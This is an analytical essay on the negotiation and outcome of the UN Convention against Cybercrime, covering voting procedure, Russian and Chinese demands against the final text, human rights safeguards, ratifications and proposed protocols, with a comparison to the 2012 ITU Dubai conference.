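Western governments did offer alternatives to a UN treaty, so it is not literally true that the result came about because they offered nothing. In the committee debate, the United States asked members to let the expert group finish its work in 2021 and then hear its recommendations. Canada, Australia and four others pointed to the Budapest Convention as a working standard. The European Union's representative said it was already paying for cybercrime training in developing countries. New America had urged Western governments to do more of this after the 2018 vote.

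But none of this matched Russia's offer of an equal part in writing the rules. The Budapest Convention had already been written, and the expert group had spent eight years without agreeing on a treaty. A government that wanted a UN treaty could reasonably see the Western proposal as a request to wait.

A better offer might have changed the result, since the resolution would have failed by 69 to 70 if ten of the 79 states that voted yes had voted no. But when the United States put forward a rival text on information security in 2018, the Assembly adopted both, so a rival treaty proposal might have attracted many votes without taking any from Russia. Western governments also had a serious case for delay, since most thought a new treaty unnecessary and would have been proposing something they did not want. The lack of an attractive alternative probably contributed to their defeat, but the record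 does not establish that it caused it.

### The fight over procedure

The new committee first met in New York from 10 to 12 May 2021, after the pandemic had twice delayed the meeting. Russia and the United States had each proposed terms of work, then agreed on a compromise. Other delegations saw it late, and several objected on the last day. The chair began arranging informal talks.

On 24 May Russia submitted the compromise to the Assembly for a vote two days later. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, noted that this cut those talks off. The debate, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *71st plenary meeting* (2021), was bad-tempered. Brazil's delegate complained that the text had been "negotiated behind closed doors", a criticism of both Washington and Moscow. The American delegate now opposed the text her government had helped to write,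 because of the way Russia had submitted it.

The dispute over where to negotiate cut across the usual blocs. Austria and Switzerland wanted every negotiating session in Vienna, where the UN's crime experts work. A compromise would have put all six there and only the closing session in New York. Haiti, speaking for 14 Caribbean states, objected that many small countries have diplomats in New York but none in Vienna. Its amendment put three of the six sessions in each city. Russia supported it, Britain called it sensible, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

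Britain's amendment on observers let the committee as a whole, but no single government, exclude non-governmental organisations without formal UN consultative status. Britain's delegate correctly pointed out that Russia opposed vetoes over the treaty but wanted them over observers, and Russia's delegate correctly replied that Britain wanted consensus on the treaty but voting on observers. India, Armenia and Uganda voted with Britain, although all three had sponsored Russia's 2019 resolution.

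The decision rule mattered most, because the compromise could have let a simple majority settle disputed points. The European Union's representative said the EU had been ready to accept the compromise on 12 May. Russia's haste gave the EU and others a reason to reopen it, and they backed Brazil's amendment to require a two-thirds majority. Russia might have kept the simple majority if it had waited, although the objections on 12 May suggest it would have faced a challenge anyway.

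Comparing the named votes on Brazil's amendment with those in the committee in November 2019 shows how Russia lost its majority:

| Position on Russia's treaty proposal, November 2019 | For two-thirds, May 2021 | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (88) | 7 | 40 | 24 | 17 |
| No (58) | 55 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Abstained (34) | 23 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Did not vote (13) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

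The amendment's backers kept almost all of Russia's earlier opponents and won over two-thirds of the abstainers. Fewer than half of the governments that had wanted a treaty voted to make it easy for a majority to dictate its contents. Malaysia, Nigeria and Iraq switched sides to support the amendment, as did three sponsors of Russia's proposal (Antigua and Barbuda, Madagascar and Nauru). Malaysia's delegate said a high threshold would force the committee to find wording that two-thirds of states could support.

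Brazil had voted for Russia's resolution in committee in 2018 and abstained a year later. That record made Brazil's amendment harder to dismiss as Western obstruction. Russia's delegate tried anyway, noting that opponents of the treaty had first proposed parts of the amendment.

### How the two-thirds rule constrained its opponents

After the vote, Russia's delegate said that the new rule would "significantly complicate work" in the committee. If countries had voted as they did in December 2019, Russia's side would have fallen 14 votes short of passing a disputed clause, and 47 votes against would have been enough to block it.

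The voting threshold mattered when Russia, China and others sought to include offences such as extremism and "incitement to subversive activities". Western states and others objected, and in January 2023 delegates moved the proposals out of the main session into informal groups. If consensus failed, the supporters could no longer rely on a majority like that of 2019. They had to persuade governments that had shown, by voting for the threshold, that they did not want contested law.

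The amendment's opponents could not easily use the rule to block proposals either. At the committee's last session, in August 2024, 31 governments including Russia and China joined a general statement, according to the United Nations. That is fewer than the 44 needed to block a proposal when 130 states vote yes or no, as they did in May 2021.

The first negotiating session opened on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Bannelier dates the decline of Russia's influence over the talks to the invasion. Some of Russia's proposals might have failed under a simple majority too, but the two-thirds rule meant that they could not pass by a narrow margin over half.

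### The United States from rejection to conditional acceptance

In November 2019 the American delegate told the Third Committee that a treaty would be "no more than a stack of paper" without the states that receive most requests for electronic evidence, including his own. He was rejecting the idea, but he also identified America's bargaining strength, because a cybercrime treaty is less useful to everyone if the country where many of the largest internet companies are based does not take part.

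After the United States lost the vote, the question it faced changed from whether there should be a treaty to who would write it. By May 2021 it was negotiating terms of work directly with Russia, and it then co-sponsored Brazil's amendment. During the talks it belonged to a coalition, mostly of states aligned with the Budapest Convention, that wanted a narrow criminal justice treaty with human rights safeguards. Seger says this coalition largely determined the outcome, and notes that the core provisions on offences, police powers and cooperation came from the Budapest Convention.

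The United States had opposed the treaty five years earlier, but it joined the consensus when the Third Committee approved the finished text in November 2024. Its delegation said the country was unlikely to sign or ratify the convention until the parties had put meaningful human rights protections into practice. The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December, according to the UN Information Service Vienna.

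### What did Russia want?

Russia said it wanted a treaty because crime crosses borders and national laws do not match. Both points are true, but they are hard to accept as the main reason when so many criminal groups work from Russia. Seger argues that Russian authorities largely leave these groups alone as long as they attack targets abroad, and Russia did not need a treaty to arrest them.

Russia's motives more likely came from its wider campaign. The Russian Foreign Ministry announced in December 2019 that the resolution "essentially enhances states' digital sovereignty over their information space", a goal that goes beyond fighting fraud. Seger and Bannelier both think Russia also hoped to weaken the Budapest Convention. If so, the plan backfired, because the UN talks drew attention to the older treaty. Five more African and South American states, including Nigeria and Brazil, had joined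 it by January 2023.

Russia made concessions in 2021 to get the cybercrime talks started, which would have been unnecessary if failure had served it as well as success. This undercuts the claim in The Cipher Brief's *The UN Cybercrime Convention is Digital Solidarity's First Real Test*, a 2024 opinion article, that Russia could not lose. The article argues that Russia could have claimed a gap in international law on cybercrime if the talks had failed, and would have won outright if its own version had passed. It leaves out that the talks succeeded with a text that was mostly not Russia's.

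Russia may have wanted credit for a successful treaty, which would fit this result. It can present itself as the country that gave the UN its first convention on cybercrime, and use that as a precedent for the information security convention it still wants. It fought to keep "information and communications technology systems" in the title, and the long official name is the compromise. If Russia had only wanted to control online content, it would have had good reason to reject the final text. Instead, it let the General Assembly adopt the convention without a vote, after securing a promise of further talks on a protocol that could add offences.

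## What did authoritarian states ask for in the cybercrime convention, and what did they get?

In 2021 Russia sought a treaty that would make extremism, subversion and misleading online content international crimes. The final treaty covers hacking, fraud and the sexual abuse of children. Meduza, a Russian news site based abroad, focuses on this contrast in its explainer (Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, 2026). The contrast is accurate for the list of crimes, but Russia and its partners got much more of what they wanted on evidence sharing, partly because many democracies wanted similar rules.

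### What Russia and China proposed

The most systematic account of the demands comes from Sukumar and Basu (2024), in *Back to the territorial state*. The two Leiden University researchers worked mainly from six documents:

- Russia's full draft convention of 2021 and China's written suggestions of 2022
- two joint proposals that Russia, China and several developing countries submitted in June and September 2022
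- the April and September 2023 versions of the chair's draft, in which delegations entered their edits under their own names

The edited drafts show who proposed, backed or opposed a particular phrase. Sukumar and Basu also watched recordings of the public sessions up to September 2023 and checked their reading against press coverage and writing by diplomats and lawyers. They sorted the proposals into those meant to limit what Western governments and their intelligence agencies can do on open networks and those meant to extend a state's control over people, companies and data at home and abroad.

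The study is good evidence of what states asked for and who sided with them, but weaker evidence of their motives or of the final bargaining. There is no public record of the informal groups that discussed the most disputed crimes from January 2023, and the named edits stop eleven months before the committee agreed the final text. The two aims are the researchers' interpretation, and a government may want a special offence of attacking power stations simply because it fears such attacks.

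The table compares the demands with the convention's final text. The middle column lists the states that spoke in support of the Russian or Chinese position in September 2023, according to Sukumar and Basu.

| Demand | Open supporters, September 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| A long list of ordinary crimes committed online, including crimes of content | Egypt, Iran, Venezuela (for the whole list) | Only child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images (Articles 14 to 16) |
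| A separate crime of interfering with critical information infrastructure | Belarus, Burkina Faso, Egypt, Iran, Venezuela | No separate crime, but a state may punish such attacks more heavily (Article 21) |
| Fewer grounds for refusing legal assistance | Egypt, Morocco, Tanzania | Discrimination stays as a ground, but political offences are not one (Article 40) |
| Common rules on electronic evidence in criminal trials | Belarus, Cuba, Pakistan | No such rules |
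| Weaker human rights clauses | Burkina Faso, Venezuela, Vietnam | Clauses remain (Articles 6 and 24) |
| Wider jurisdiction over acts abroad | Belarus, Nicaragua, Syria | A state may claim jurisdiction over crimes committed against it, but not over every act with effects on its territory (Article 22) |
| Criminal liability and codes of conduct for internet companies | Egypt, Venezuela | States are only to encourage better security (Article 53) |

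No demand had more than five open supporters besides its sponsors. Most developing countries stayed silent, which does not show that they were opposed. But when Russia tried to narrow the grounds for refusing legal assistance, Algeria, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Kenya and Lebanon opposed it alongside the European Union and the United States, even though Algeria had sponsored Russia's 2019 resolution.

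Russia and China also negotiated differently. When the chair dropped Russia's proposals from the September 2023 draft, Russia wrote them back in. China revived only a few of its own, on public safety, online drug trafficking and money laundering, and it did not back Russia's attempt to delete the general human rights article. Sukumar and Basu suggest that China has more to lose economically and preferred a modest treaty to none, which is a plausible guess about its motive.

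### Crimes of content

Articles 7 to 17 of the convention require its parties to criminalize eleven kinds of conduct, including breaking into systems, intercepting data, computer fraud and laundering the proceeds. Only the articles on child sexual abuse material and on intimate images shared without consent criminalize the content itself.

Russia proposed criminalizing the use of digital data to mislead users, and China proposed criminalizing the spread of false information. Neither proposal seems to have reached the final rounds. Russia and several developing countries also wanted a clause preserving each state's freedom to criminalize any other intentional online act that caused "significant damage", a threshold that nobody defined. In the last session, Russia was still asking for an article on extremism, arms and drug trafficking, and crimes involving young people, according to CADE's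 *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*.

It got Article 4 instead. If a state belongs to another UN convention that makes something a crime, such as drug trafficking, it must ensure that the act is also a crime when committed online. Article 4 specifies that it creates no new crimes under the cybercrime convention. It does not cover extremism, because no UN convention defines that as a crime. The preamble mentions terrorism and several kinds of trafficking but imposes no duties.

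Losing the list of crimes also limited what Russia got on extradition. Article 37 of the convention covers extradition only for crimes that the convention establishes, and only if the act is a crime in both countries. The convention therefore doesn't give governments the kind of basis for extraditing dissidents that the SCO's treaties do.

None of this limits what a state may punish at home. Article 59 lets parties adopt stricter measures against the crimes the convention covers, and the convention doesn't require Russia to repeal any law.

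### The word "cybercrime"

The dispute over the title was about the treaty's scope. "Cybercrime" usually suggests attacks on computers and a few crimes that depend on them, while the phrase in the committee's mandate, "the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes", could cover any crime in which someone used a phone. The September 2023 draft that the UN Office on Drugs and Crime published (UNODC (2023)) still had both phrases in square brackets, which usually mark wording that delegations have not agreed on.

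In August 2024 most delegations wanted the short title, "United Nations Convention against Cybercrime". The United States argued that everyone understands the word "cybercrime". Russia replied that the word did not match the mandate and that states had never agreed on its meaning. The committee adopted the short title with a long subtitle. Russia dissociated itself from the consensus on the title and said it would attach an interpretive statement when it signed or ratified.

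Russia didn't get the title it wanted, but the convention uses much of its vocabulary. The text never defines "cybercrime". Its articles refer to an "information and communications technology system", which Article 2 defines as any device or group of connected devices that processes electronic data automatically, including an ordinary phone. Russia also wanted the crimes to cover "unlawful" acts, which would have left their meaning to each country's legislation. The text instead uses "without right", the phrase in the Budapest Convention, which leaves more room for defences such as authorised security testing.

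### The human rights clauses

Article 6(1) requires parties to carry out the convention consistently with their obligations under international human rights law. Article 6(2) bars any interpretation of the convention that would permit the "suppression of human rights or fundamental freedoms", including freedom of expression, conscience, opinion, religion, assembly and association.

Under Article 24, each state's own law must contain safeguards on the powers that the convention requires police to have, such as searching computers, ordering companies to hand over data and intercepting messages. The safeguards must protect human rights in line with the state's international obligations and include the principle of proportionality. They must also include review by a judge or another independent body, but only "as appropriate". The same safeguards apply when a state uses these powers on behalf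 of another state.

Both articles depend on a state's existing obligations. China, for example, has signed but never ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, so requiring China to respect its existing obligations adds less than the same requirement does for Brazil, which has ratified the treaty.

Even so, several governments still opposed the human rights clauses in the final session. According to CADE's account, Cuba, Iran and Russia complained that the draft had too many references to human rights and too few to crimes. China and Iraq argued that rights should not obstruct police cooperation. New Zealand, Canada, Switzerland and the United States answered that cooperation would suffer without the clauses. The clauses have practical as well as moral value, because governments and courts are less likely to grant a request for data if they distrust it.

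### Iran's votes

The committee had failed to agree in early 2024, and the final session was its second attempt to finish. The chair, an Algerian diplomat, reminded delegates that the two-thirds rule would apply if consensus failed. Iran then demanded votes on deleting parts of Articles 6, 14, 16 and 24, and lost every vote.

The vote on whether to delete the second paragraph of Article 6 drew the most attention. Press reports at the time gave the count as 23 for deletion and 102 against, with 26 abstentions. Russia, India, Sudan, Venezuela, Syria, North Korea and Libya were among the 23, according to Wikipedia's article on the convention. Deletion needed a two-thirds majority, or 84 of the 125 votes cast. It would also have failed under a simple majority, so the two-thirds rule, which Brazil had proposed in 2021, did not decide this vote.

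Iran's case on Articles 14 and 16 had little to do with political freedom. It wanted to delete the words "without right", which it feared could be read as allowing some people to hold sexual images of children. It also wanted to delete a paragraph letting states limit the crime to images of real people, arguing that this exception contradicts an existing UN protocol on children's rights. Egypt, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia shared the worry about "without right". Japan and Switzerland defended those words, and Switzerland pointed out that investigators need to handle such material. Not every vote that Iran lost was therefore an attack on human rights, although those on Articles 6 and 24 were votes against safeguards.

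After the votes, the committee approved the text as a whole by consensus. Costa Rica regretted that the text did not expressly allow states to refuse help in political cases, and called the convention "not perfect but possible". Syria kept its reservations about the rights clauses but joined the consensus. Nigeria dissociated itself from parts of Article 14, and Cuba said it did not feel bound by certain provisions. The chair credited the unity of the European Union, the Caribbean states and the Pacific islands with bringing the talks to a close, according to the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *Reconvened concluding session of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2024).

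The losing states had good reason not to force a final vote. They would probably have lost it, and the text already gave them a UN treaty, broad sharing of evidence and a way to add more crimes to the treaty later.

### Evidence of any serious crime

Articles 35 and 40 require parties to help one another collect and share electronic evidence of the convention's own crimes and of any "serious crime", which Article 2 defines as an offence with a maximum penalty of at least four years in prison. The definition does not specify whose law sets the penalty, and a state asking for help will naturally rely on its own. A government can therefore bring almost any act within the convention by raising the maximum sentence for it to four years.

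Authoritarian states were not alone in wanting broad rules on electronic evidence. Walker and Oliveira (2024) observe in *The final call* that collecting and sharing such evidence was the main objective of many countries, which got the wide scope they wanted. New Zealand worried that the cooperation rules went beyond the convention's purpose. But the Budapest Convention, which Western governments had defended as the model, goes further than the new convention and covers electronic evidence of any criminal offence.

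The two conventions differ in who can join. Parties to the Budapest Convention can veto most newcomers from outside the Council of Europe, which gives them some control over who can send them requests, whereas any state can join the UN convention. The same rule carries more risk when North Korea, which signed the UN convention in Hanoi, may use it.

The duty to help is broad, so the grounds for refusing matter. Under Article 40, a state may refuse if the act is not a crime in both countries (the dual criminality rule), but it may also choose to help anyway. It may also refuse if it thinks helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests, or if its own law would forbid the same step in a similar domestic case. It need not help if it has substantial grounds for believing that the request aims to punish someone for their sex, race, language, religion, nationality,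 ethnic origin or political opinions.

Russia tried and failed to delete the paragraph on discrimination and political opinions. Costa Rica, supported by France, Canada, Liechtenstein and the United States, failed to add political offences as a separate ground for refusal, which the Budapest Convention includes. Russia, Nigeria and Pakistan objected that the term was subjective and open to misuse. The omission makes some difference, but a state that suspects a political prosecution can usually rely on the political opinions clause.

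Russia had one clear success. It had long opposed Article 32 of the Budapest Convention, and the UN convention has no equivalent. Police who want messages stored in another country must go through that country's government, although Article 27 of the UN convention lets a country's authorities order companies that offer services there to hand over basic subscriber details. Parties to the Budapest Convention can keep using Article 32 among themselves.

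### A request for a blogger's messages

Suppose that Country A charges a blogger with discrediting the authorities, a crime that carries up to five years in prison. The blogger's messages are on a company's servers in Country B. Both countries are parties to the UN convention, and they have no other treaty on legal assistance. (If they had one, its terms would normally replace most of the procedure in Article 40, including the grounds for refusal.)

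| Situation | What Country B must, may or must not do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum sentence is five years | The act counts as a serious crime, so the duty to cooperate on evidence applies | 2, 35 |
| A asks B to preserve the messages | B must have them kept for at least 60 days, even if the act is legal in B, unless a limited exception applies | 42 |
| A asks for the stored messages | B must help unless it has a ground for refusing | 40, 44 |
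| The act is not a crime in B | B may refuse, and may also choose to help | 40(8) |
| B thinks helping would harm its essential interests | B may refuse | 40(21) |
| B has substantial grounds to think A is punishing political opinions | B has no duty to help | 40(22) |
| B's data protection law does not allow the transfer | B has no duty to transfer the data | 36 |
| Handing over the messages would breach B's human rights obligations | B must not hand them over | 6(1) |
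| A asks B to intercept new messages as they are sent | B must try to help, but only as far as its treaties or laws permit | 46 |
| A asks B to extradite the blogger | The convention gives no basis for it, because this is not one of its crimes | 37 |

A government that wants to refuse a request can easily do so. Suppose country A seeks country B's help against a blogger who criticised the authorities. If such criticism is legal in B, B can refuse for lack of dual criminality, meaning that the act is not a crime in both countries. Country A cannot get round this by calling the act fraud or extremism, because Article 35 bases the test on what the blogger did, not on the name of the offence. B must consult A before refusing on some grounds, and must always give reasons.

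The blogger is least protected at the preservation stage. Each party must have an office that answers urgent requests at any hour, and B cannot ordinarily refuse to preserve data merely because the act is legal there. A state that normally requires dual criminality can reserve the right to refuse, but only where it has reason to believe that the request would not meet that condition later. B can also refuse if it sees a threat to its essential interests or suspects persecution, but an official has to recognise that the case raises one of these concerns. Country A can ask B not to tell the blogger about the request.

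If B wants to help, little can prevent it. Dual criminality and the political opinions clause allow B to refuse but do not require it to. Only Article 6 and B's own law can make the transfer unlawful, and B judges for itself whether they do. Another party could in principle take B to arbitration or the International Court of Justice under Article 63, but states may opt out of that procedure when they join, and the blogger cannot use it. The blogger might have a remedy in B's courts, if they are independent.

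The outcome therefore depends mostly on B. If B is Germany, the blogger is probably safe from disclosure, though perhaps not from a temporary preservation order. If B punishes the same kind of speech, the convention gives its police a lawful and possibly secret way to hand over the messages.

### Two verdicts on the result

Seger thinks democracies largely wrote the treaty, and the record of demands supports him on the crimes and the police powers. Russia's proposals on extremism, misleading content, critical infrastructure and internet companies all failed or shrank to optional clauses. States voted by more than four to one to keep the rights clauses. The EU's representative told the closing meeting that the safeguards would set a new benchmark for international cooperation. For many signatories, this is the only global treaty that requires them to apply proportionality when they intercept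 messages or search computers.

Critics argue that the treaty still gives states a legal channel for repression. *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, calls it a platform for state control of the internet that makes democracies complicit in repression. Nick Ashton-Hart, who led the technology industry's delegation at the talks, described it on Lawfare's podcast as a "secret data access system". He had told governments that most of the data they wanted was in private hands, and asked how much cooperation they could expect after ignoring the companies' warnings.

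FDD goes too far when it suggests that Russia could use the treaty to force Washington to help it. The United States has not joined, and if it did, it could refuse the blogger request on several grounds. The worry is more convincing for countries with neither a strong commitment to free speech nor a close alliance with the requesting state. Their officials may get requests from governments with which they had no treaty before, and may approve them routinely. Allied autocracies would gain less, since they already help one another. Nobody can measure these effects yet, because the convention is not in force.

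Techdirt's *UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2024) accepts much of both views. It credits democratic states with removing problematic crimes and providing at least a basis for guardrails, but still finds the treaty deeply flawed. That seems right, because the two verdicts mostly concern different chapters. Democracies controlled the list of acts that every party must punish, but they did not keep political prosecutions out of the evidence rules. They also wanted wide evidence sharing, so Russia did not simply impose it on them.

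### Many signatures, three ratifications

The 72 countries that signed the convention in Hanoi included Russia, China, Iran, Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Nicaragua and Venezuela, but also Australia, Brazil, France, South Africa, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Fiji, Mauritius, Tajikistan, Colombia, Germany and Estonia had also signed by the end of June 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed, including Canada and two-thirds of the EU's members (Propp 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*).

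The United States has not signed. In January 2026 it said it "continues to review and consider" the treaty, which faces significant opposition at home. Japan, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland were also missing from the list of signatories in July 2026, as were India and Indonesia, which had sponsored Russia's 2019 resolution.

Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the convention, which needs 40 ratifications to take effect. In the 2024 talks, Russia wanted a threshold of 30, arguing that the need was urgent, and Mexico wanted 60. Russia has not ratified the convention. According to Meduza, the government is due to submit it to the Duma, Russia's lower house, by the end of 2026, with reservations whose extent is not yet known.

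No democracy has ratified the convention yet, and the three autocracies that have, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, each limited what they agreed to. Qatar declared that it is not bound by Articles 14, 15 and 16, on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, because they conflict with Islamic law, national legislation and its social values. Many governments cited these same articles to show the convention's worth. Azerbaijan used options in the text to narrow several of the hacking crimes. Vietnam declared that it would apply the convention according to its own constitution and laws and on the basis of reciprocity. All three opted out of compulsory arbitration and the International Court of Justice.

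### The deadlock over observers

Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the States Parties will review how it works. The committee met in Vienna in late January 2026 to draft the conference's rules of procedure but failed, mainly because of disagreement over whether companies, academics and civil society groups could take part. Ian Tennant of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, which wants broader participation, described how the talks broke down.

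The EU, other Western states, Japan and some Latin American countries wanted organisations with UN consultative status to be admitted automatically. Russia, Iran, North Korea and the African Group, represented by Egypt, wanted much stricter vetting, no outsiders in the technical working groups and limits on criticism of particular governments. The chair, Brazil's ambassador Eduardo Paes Saboia, offered compromises that would admit organisations with consultative status, let states object to others and close some meetings. On the last day the African Group formally rejected his final version.

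Russia could not have presented this as a dispute between the West and everyone else without the African Group. Many governments in the group had defended human rights clauses in 2023. The group's position on observers followed the model of the UN convention against organised crime, which keeps outsiders out of its working groups. Tennant blames that model for the weak review of that convention. The United States, a leading voice in the earlier talks, was absent.

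Saboia said that cybercriminals were "very happy with the result". The Vietnamese government paid for some of the interpretation because the UN's budget could not cover a full week. Informal talks have continued, based on a Mexican proposal. According to Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, governments still disagree about how long accreditation should last, when observers may speak and whether they may refer to particular countries.

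### A protocol on further crimes

When the General Assembly adopted the convention in resolution 79/243, it also asked the committee to negotiate a draft protocol on matters including additional crimes. In August 2024, Pakistan and Nigeria had supported early talks on a protocol, while Chile, France, Germany, Malaysia, Mexico and the Netherlands thought it too soon. Tennant expected the subject to wait until the rules of procedure were ready, but the committee's secretariat invited written proposals in 2026. A formal session on the protocol is due in Vienna from 18 to 29 January 2027, according to the title of the Austrian Parliament's *Draft EU submission in view of the formal session* (2026).

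Russia's proposed protocol, dated June 2026, revives much of what Russia failed to get into the convention. According to Anjum and Abdalla, it covers terrorism, extremism, public disorder, offences involving historical content, inducement to suicide, several kinds of trafficking and the criminal use of AI. It again includes a catch-all for intentional acts that cause substantial harm, and it would add online undercover operations and electronic surveillance. Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, presented the protocol to the Security Council in August as a way to stop terrorists from using new technologies, according to RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency. Other governments find terrorism the hardest item on Russia's list to dismiss.

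China's proposal covers terrorism, extortion, online gambling, prohibited goods and intellectual property, and would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. Advertising, payment and technical support companies could also be liable if they knew or should have known that criminals were using their services. That standard is broader than the one for service providers in the 2023 drafts, which required intent.

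Other governments have raised online scams, trafficking and, in Brazil's case, violence against women and children, which are not pretexts for censorship. The EU wants evidence of a gap before anyone drafts new crimes. Britain would ask whether the convention is insufficient and whether other treaties already fill the gap. Norway opposes new crimes where technology does not materially change the nature, scale or impact of the act. The United States argued that talks are premature because nobody has yet tested the convention, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*.

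The convention's rules make a quick victory for Russia unlikely. Under Article 62, the Conference cannot consider a protocol for adoption until the convention has at least 60 parties, and it now has three. If consensus fails, adoption requires two-thirds of the parties present and voting. Under Article 61, a protocol binds only the states that join it.

But only parties will have a vote, so governments outside the convention cannot help block a protocol. If 60 parties voted, 40 votes would adopt a protocol and 21 would block it. If all 27 EU members ratified, they could block one by themselves at any meeting where 80 or fewer parties voted. Western governments that dislike the convention therefore have a reason to join it, but each one that joins brings the total closer to the 60 parties Russia needs.

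## What happened when the same dispute went to the UN's telecommunications agency?

In Dubai in December 2012, Russia, China and many African and Arab governments outvoted Western ones at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, and got their wording into a treaty, but 55 of the states it was meant to bind refused to sign. Both sides have since carried the argument into technical standards and elections for the agency's posts. In the cybercrime talks, by contrast, Russia's side won the vote to start a treaty but then lost control of much of its contents.

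### Why governments take internet questions to the ITU

European governments founded the ITU's predecessor in 1865 so that telegrams could cross borders. The ITU now has 194 members and divides radio frequencies and satellite orbits among them under a binding treaty, the Radio Regulations. It also manages telephone country codes, writes voluntary technical standards called Recommendations, and helps poorer countries build networks.

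The ITU has no comparable authority over the internet, where ICANN coordinates names and addresses and the IETF writes most of the protocols. A government that dislikes this arrangement has an equal vote at the ITU and a sympathetic audience. The delegates come from communications ministries, many of which once ran the national telephone monopoly, and they are used to a system in which each state licenses the operators on its territory and hands out telephone numbers. Applied to the internet, that system would let a state decide who gets an address and which companies may carry traffic.

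The ITU has expanded its internet work since its 1998 conference, according to the Internet Society, and members still disagree about how far it should go. ITU Resolution 102 concerns the agency's role in international internet policy and in managing domain names and addresses. In June 2011 Vladimir Putin, then Russia's prime minister, met the ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré of Mali, and spoke of establishing "international control over the Internet" through the agency.

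### Dubai, December 2012

The treaty under revision was the 1988 International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs), which set principles for how telephone companies connect international calls and share the revenue. Most of those companies were state monopolies at the time, and the text did not mention the internet. In 2006 the ITU's members decided, in Resolution 146, to hold a conference in 2012 to revise the treaty.

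The ITU kept the proposals behind a password for members. In June 2012 Jerry Brito and Eli Dourado, researchers at George Mason University in Virginia, set up a website called WCITLeaks, where anyone with access could post them anonymously. The leaked papers showed that a lobby of European telephone companies, like authoritarian governments, wanted to bring the internet into the treaty. The lobby wanted content companies such as Google to pay for the traffic they sent. Both houses of the US Congress unanimously passed a resolution against ITU control of the internet. Touré promised that the conference would make decisions by consensus rather than by voting.

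The conference opened on 3 December. Russia had already proposed a new article on the internet, and on 8 December WCITLeaks published a broader proposal that named Russia, China, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Algeria, Sudan and Egypt as sponsors. The proposal declared that states have a sovereign right to make internet policy and to regulate the "national Internet segment". It also gave them equal rights to manage internet names, numbers and addresses, which would have moved ICANN's work to governments. Egypt said it had not agreed to the document, and the sponsors withdrew it on 10 December.

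The conference then looked for a compromise that would keep the internet out of the treaty and address it in an attached, nonbinding resolution. The draft resolution repeated the 2005 Tunis Agenda's statement that all governments should have an equal role in international internet governance, and invited them to set out their positions on internet policy at ITU meetings. The United States objected even to the nonbinding resolution.

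In the early hours of 13 December the chair, Mohamed Al-Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, asked delegates to raise their nameplates so that he could gauge opinion in the room. He saw more plates in favour and declared the resolution adopted. When Spain's delegate asked whether that had been a vote, he said it had not.

The vote that evening was on a different subject, a proposal by African governments to state in the preamble that member states have a right of access to international telecommunication services. The preamble already committed states to apply the treaty in line with their human rights obligations. The addition appealed to governments under American sanctions, such as Sudan, Cuba and Iran, because some American companies refused to serve their citizens. Western delegates objected that human rights belong to people, not states. Iran called for a vote, and the amendment passed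 by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions.

The head of the American delegation, Terry Kramer, announced almost at once that the United States would not sign. Britain, Canada and others followed. On 14 December, 89 of the 144 eligible states signed.

The signatories included Russia, China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, but also Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea. The countries that did not sign included India, Kenya, Peru and the Philippines, as well as Belarus and Armenia, which usually side with Russia.

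### Did the treaty justify the refusal?

The final text was much milder than the leaked proposal. Its first article states that the treaty does not address the content of telecommunications. New articles cover network security and "unsolicited bulk electronic communications" (spam), but the spam article says only that states "should endeavour" to act. Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project, who opposes ITU control of the internet, blamed the breakdown partly on "ITU phobia" in the United States.

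Kramer worried that even a mildly worded article on spam could give governments an excuse to filter other things, because a network has to examine messages to filter spam. He also objected to any internet resolution because governments could cite it later to claim a larger role for the ITU. That fear was reasonable, given how often Russia had quoted old UN texts in new ones. But a state that wanted to filter messages in 2012 did not need the treaty's permission, and neither article would have required any other state to help it. By the earlier standard of whether a rule would help a government suppress its opponents, the leaked proposal easily qualifies and the adopted treaty barely does.

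The procedure probably did as much damage as the wording. Governments had come expecting consensus, but in the space of a day the chair adopted a disputed resolution by counting nameplates and a majority voted through an amendment. The amendment won 77 of 110 votes, or 70 per cent, so only a consensus rule would have stopped it, not a two-thirds rule like the one that later constrained Russia in the cybercrime talks. In the end 55 countries withheld their signatures, including most of those where the large internet companies and network operators were based.

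### One treaty in two versions

The 2012 version took effect on 1 January 2015, but only among the states that had accepted it. Under the ordinary law of treaties, the 1988 text still applies between a state that accepted the new version and one that did not, so both versions remain in force.

This causes little trouble in practice. ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) records that one group of members surveyed the operators in its region and found none that used either version of the treaty. Telephone companies now mostly rely on commercial contracts. Another group surveyed its own region and found that operators there do apply the rules, both directly and through their contracts with each other. The documents the report lists suggest that European governments and a post-Soviet regional body ran these surveys, and each result supported the position of the side that ran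 it.

The disagreement over what to do next predates the surveys. Some members see no problem in having two versions. Others want a single text that everyone applies, as with the Radio Regulations, and think the split harms the ITU's image. Since 2017, three expert groups open to all members have held sixteen meetings on the question without settling it.

### New IP

China's largest attempt to change the internet through the ITU used the standards process, in which companies can propose work and standards don't need ratification. In September 2019 Huawei, the Chinese network equipment maker, presented a plan called "New IP" to the ITU's standards advisory group in Geneva. China Mobile, China Unicom and the Chinese industry ministry supported the plan. The Financial Times brought it to wider attention in March 2020.

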